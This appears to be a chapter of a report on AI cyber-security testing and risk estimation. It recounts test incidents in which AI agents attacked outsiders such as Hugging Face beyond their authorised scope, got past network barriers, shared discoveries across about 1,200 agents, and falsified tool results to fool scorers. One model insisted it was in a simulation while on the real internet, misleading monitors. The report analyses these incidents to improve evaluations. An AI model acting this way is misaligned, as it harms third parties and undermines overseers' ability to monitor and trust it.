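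Anthropic has withdrawn its initial judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures, which it had made because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. The models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 generally carried on when researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, and stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

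| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the barrier | Allowed for downloading tools | Open by mistake |
| Cooperation between agents | About 1,200 shared a message board | Later agents reused what an earlier one had left | None |
| How the testers found out | A security alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | A security alert on the fourth day | A search of old transcripts |

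Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

### The tested agent as an adversary

All three organisations were measuring how well a model could attack, but none had fully allowed for the model attacking someone other than the target. AISI had considered escape, and in March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox. Its virtual machines protected its own systems in July, but its threat model should also have listed outsiders, such as the maintainer of a GitHub project, among those to protect.

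OpenAI had designed its controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with prohibited destinations, so it had partly planned for agents causing harm, but not for hundreds of them finding unknown flaws in the barrier and sharing their discoveries. It now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that a single flaw cannot defeat them all. Anthropic made the simpler mistake of assuming that an environment described as offline was actually offline.

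Siddik treats the test environment as part of the security boundary and proposes that, before a run, testers list every tool, credential and network route, try the routes, and decide who can pause the run and who will notify outsiders. Trying the routes would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, although a clear rule about pausing might have ended that test in June.

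Testers also have to protect their records from the agent. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. The cases they found were small and obvious attempts to fool the scoring program, not people. More successful falsification could hide an attack from a monitor that relies on the transcript, so testers need a separate record of network traffic that the agent can't alter.

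### What the testers changed

After discovering the incident, AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. In August it announced that it would no longer grant internet access by default, and that staff would have to justify it each time. It also promised to use monitoring that could block an action during a run, and to check that each task has a solution within its scope.

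In August, AISI was also building finer network controls into the cyber ranges, auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and settling the scope of an independent review by METR. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI refined its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the result may be weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack.

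Anthropic's results show that relying on a model's reasoning is risky. Its new monitors that read reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, also warns that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough.

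### What an offline test loses

Removing internet access may make a test only slightly less realistic when everything the attacker needs is inside the network. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy without internet access in all 12 runs. The loss of realism may be greater for a weaker model that needs to look things up or download tools.

Unless testers simulate the missing online services, an offline test can't show whether a model would research a company's staff, deceive them, or reach the company through public software the company depends on. Those actions are among the ones that alarmed AISI in July.

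A simulated service might be a copy of a package repository, or an invented code-sharing site with people or other models playing the maintainers. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target. The tests differ, so both results can be true, but a perfect score in one simulation evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

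The simulated service also has to be separate from the real one. OpenAI's package service was meant to keep agents from contacting public repositories directly, but it stayed connected to them and became the route out of the test environment. A copy with no connection is safer, but it goes out of date and may look artificial.

Models may also behave differently when they think nobody can be hurt. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The 30% could mean that they would sometimes harm real people, or only that they recognised a harmless exercise. Their statements don't settle the question, because Mythos 5 had also claimed to be in a simulation while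 it was on the real internet.

Better simulations could make this problem worse, because they give a model less reason to trust signs that a system is real. One of Anthropic's research models spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that this internet was a replica of the entire real one.

Testers can name the systems a model may attack so that it doesn't have to guess. None of Anthropic's prompts did this. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging that it was out of scope, so a clear rule is useful only in addition to a barrier.

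A compromise is to let the agent request a file and have a person or program outside the sandbox fetch it. The agent could then get tools without being able to create accounts or write to strangers. AISI's finer network controls are similarly meant to keep its tests realistic enough while limiting what agents can do. The fetching program would need careful protection, because it would be in much the same position as OpenAI's package service.

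### Warnings or products of the test?

Unusual test settings may have caused these incidents. The testers had turned off safeguards and told the agents to hack something, and many of the tasks were impossible or looked that way. OpenAI calls its case an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Some of the agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. When OpenAI later added the instructions and scaffold of its public products, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that testers should retire ExploitGym because so many of its tasks are impossible. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

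The incidents can also be read as warnings about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot", and one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. People also give agents impossible tasks by accident outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent in training was given the ordinary office task of filling in a spreadsheet from linked files, but it could not open them. It tried to compromise the package service to reach the files, and failed.

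A hundredfold reduction may also leave many incidents. In OpenAI's later test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. If that rate fell by a factor of 100, the model would still go beyond its target in about one in 200 such tasks. Ordinary tasks are easier and rarely involve hacking, so the rate for most customers should be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

The first reading explains well why the behaviour was so common in these tests, but it is less reassuring about agents that work under similar conditions, such as research models inside a company or open-weight models with their safeguards removed. For those agents, the incidents are direct evidence of what can go wrong.

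The designer of the email assistant can test for a mild version of the same problem by giving it a task it can't finish, such as confirming Thursday's delivery with a supplier who never answers. The designer can hold all outgoing mail and see whether the assistant reports that it is stuck or starts writing to the supplier's other customers.

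## From test results to statements about risk

A test might show that a prepared message gets the email assistant to leak mail one time in five. The owner would rather know how likely a leak is this year and how much it would cost. Getting from the test result to those figures takes several more estimates, most of which must come from outside the laboratory.

### Capability, uplift, likelihood and harm

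The tests described earlier measure capability. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other means available. Likelihood is how often attacks happen and succeed over some period, such as a year, and harm is what the successful ones cost. A simple formula connects them:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

A test score is evidence only about the chance that an attack succeeds under the test's conditions. It doesn't measure how many groups will use the model, how often they will attack or how much their victims will lose. Uplift can change all four, for example by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried.

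The size of the uplift depends on the comparison. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI researched its targets and wrote phishing emails to them. The emails had a click rate of 54%, about the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The AI therefore gave a skilled fraudster almost no uplift in clicks, though it may have saved a lot of time. For someone who could only send ordinary phishing emails, it multiplied the clicks by 4.5.

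### Experiments with human attackers

The direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and not to others. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Experts checked the reported weaknesses and awarded points for severity.

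| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who acted against forbidden targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The model also attacked the network once on its own. It scored 76, more than the average for people using it, but never got into the internal network. Yet 65% of the people who had the model got in, compared with 15% of those without it. A test of a model alone can therefore understate the uplift it gives. It can also overstate the uplift, because some attackers don't need the help. The highest score of all, 158, went to someone working without the model.

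The study used one network and one model, and 12 of the 13 people who got inside with the model's help did so through the same web application. On a network without that application, the difference could have been much smaller.

An earlier trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, found much less uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI models from 2025, attempted three attack chains. Most differences in completion rates were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so a moderate uplift on those chains would have been hard to detect.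 Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND reported that Claude Code with newer models had solved every one of the challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. This result makes the trial a poor guide to what novices can do now, although no novices took part in the later test. Recruiting people, running the sessions and analysing the results took so long that the models used in the trial were out of date by the end.

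### How a risk model joins the estimates

A risk model starts with a scenario with a specific attacker, target and method. The modeller splits the attack into steps, gives each step a probability and a range of uncertainty, and combines them. If every step is necessary, the modeller multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, as in the earlier calculation for planted memories. Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the whole attack. If one expert gives each of ten steps a 90% chance and another gives each 80%, their estimates for the whole attack are 35% and 11%.

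Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and first estimated each factor for attackers with no useful AI, using incident data and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

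To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert, draws a random value from that expert's range for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. Each round uses only one expert's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

These risk models rely on expert judgement to link benchmark results to the real world, since no data connect a Cybench score to the number of ransomware gangs. They also treat every AI system that solves all the benchmark tasks as equally dangerous, so any further progress doesn't change their risk estimates.

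### How far the experts disagreed

Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a criminal group breaks into small companies through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals their data and encrypts their files. Murray and colleagues asked 43 specialists to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of factor and level of AI ability. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

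The estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, than for probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so it was greatest for the most capable AI.

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The researchers tested whether experts did this by correlating the width of each person's ranges with their distance from the group average. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when their estimates were further from the average and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of it.

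For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

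By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to lower the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. For example, an attack that costs $1 million nine times in ten and $50 million the tenth time costs $5.9 million on average. An estimator who replaces this with a narrow range around $1.2 million raises the typical loss but cuts the average by about 80%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

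### A Bayesian network for phishing

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that developers use Bayesian networks to define and monitor cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities (nodes), with arrows showing which nodes influence others. Each node has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest. Murray and colleagues' models are also Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley proposal puts more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores, red-team results and incident reports, and on updating the network as that evidence changes.

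Its worked example is phishing, where the final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that an attacker's AI writes at expert level and a 70% chance that the company's filter is strong.

| Quality of the email | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% opened | 30% opened |
| Ordinary | 2% opened | 12% opened |

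Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives an 11.6% chance that the employee opens the email. If a new test proves the AI always writes at expert level, the figure rises to 16%. If instead the company makes sure its filter is strong, the figure falls to 6.8%. The network can also be used to reason from an outcome to its cause. If an employee has opened such an email, the chance that the filter was weak rises from 30% to 59%.

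Jackson and colleagues drew a network of this kind but did not ask experts to fill it in. They recommend established methods for getting those estimates from experts, but someone would have to keep reviewing the network's structure and numbers. Experts can use a network to estimate how likely a harm is, but not to determine how much of it society should tolerate.

### The missing carry-over

An invented example shows why a good laboratory result may leave the risk almost unknown. Criminals using a certain model make 200 attempts a year to break into a group of defended networks, and the model succeeds in 30% of laboratory runs. If laboratory conditions matched the real ones exactly, the expected number of successes would be 60. They don't, so the calculation needs another factor, the share of the laboratory rate that carries over:

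expected successes = 200 × 0.30 × carry-over

Suppose also that the same criminals would have managed four break-ins a year without AI.

| Carry-over | Real success rate | Expected successes | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3% | 6 | 2 |
| Four fifths | 24% | 48 | 44 |

The laboratory result is the same in both rows. The carry-over combines the effects of defenders and of attackers' extra resources, which nobody has measured.

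More laboratory runs would hardly help. If the 30% came from 100 runs, the true laboratory rate probably lies between about 21% and 40%, less than a twofold range, whereas the two values for the carry-over differ by a factor of eight. Even a poor count of real break-ins would be much more useful. If investigators missed half of them, they would still expect to find about 3 under the lower value and 24 under the higher. To work out the carry-over from that count, they would also need to know roughly how many attempts had failed.

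### What developers do with the results

The large developers have frameworks that define how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most such risk management is still voluntary.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyber attacks are based on capability. According to Jackson and colleagues, version 2 of its framework rates a model "High" if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A result from a cyber range can be direct evidence of these capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is already in the next category up, "Critical". For a model in that category, a harder capability test can settle little more, and the case for release depends on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

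A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, in version 3.0 of its framework, if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to what society cares about, but no capability test can show that a model has reached the threshold, because that requires estimates of every factor in the formula. The threshold also doesn't put a number on "severe".

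Anthropic has moved furthest from preset tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold but had the stronger safeguards.

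Then the tests stopped giving clear answers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It also began to publish written reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Saturated cyber tests create the same difficulty, because a test that every new model passes can no longer show that any of them is safe.

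Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on arguments for safety and on Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together. The first four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and none is specifically for cyber attacks. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems, so 48 ordinary break-ins a year would be far too small a harm for it to cover.

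An argument about risk can include evidence that a pass mark leaves out, but it is easier to skew toward a preferred conclusion. Anthropic notes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment, and sees third-party review as the best long-term solution.

Jackson and colleagues criticise the frameworks for using words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and for comparing new models with existing AI. Suppose each of five releases raises attackers' success rate by 10% relative to the previous release. No single increase looks significant, but together they raise the rate by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Some companies have tried numerical thresholds. Magic, a smaller developer, set one at a tenfold cut in a skilled attacker's costs. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company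 later dropped that figure.

### Estimates and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people can both call an uplift "significant" when one means a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 20. Murray and colleagues also point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over decades.

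The objection is that the numbers look like measurements when many of them are guesses. People quote a figure for annual losses without its range, and a company could choose assumptions that keep it just under a limit. The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks. Engineers can record how often a type of pump fails, but attackers change their behaviour in response to the safety plan. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them.

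Jackson and colleagues answer that a Bayesian network prevents false precision because it uses ranges of probability instead of single scores. That is true only if the ranges accurately reflect the uncertainty. The ransomware experts varied widely in how they set their ranges, and the simulated experts tended to make theirs too narrow, so a range can also be falsely precise.

The objection is strong against using a model's total as a pass mark for releasing an AI system, but much weaker against using a model to find out which unknowns could change a decision. In the carry-over example, suppose each break-in costs $100,000 and the networks' owners could halve the number of break-ins by sharing a monitoring service. The service would save them $300,000 a year if the carry-over is one tenth and $2.4 million if it is four fifths. If the service costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying only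 if the carry-over is above one third, so the owners need to know only whether it is above or below that value. If it costs $200,000, it is worth buying at either one tenth or four fifths, so they can buy it without knowing which is right.
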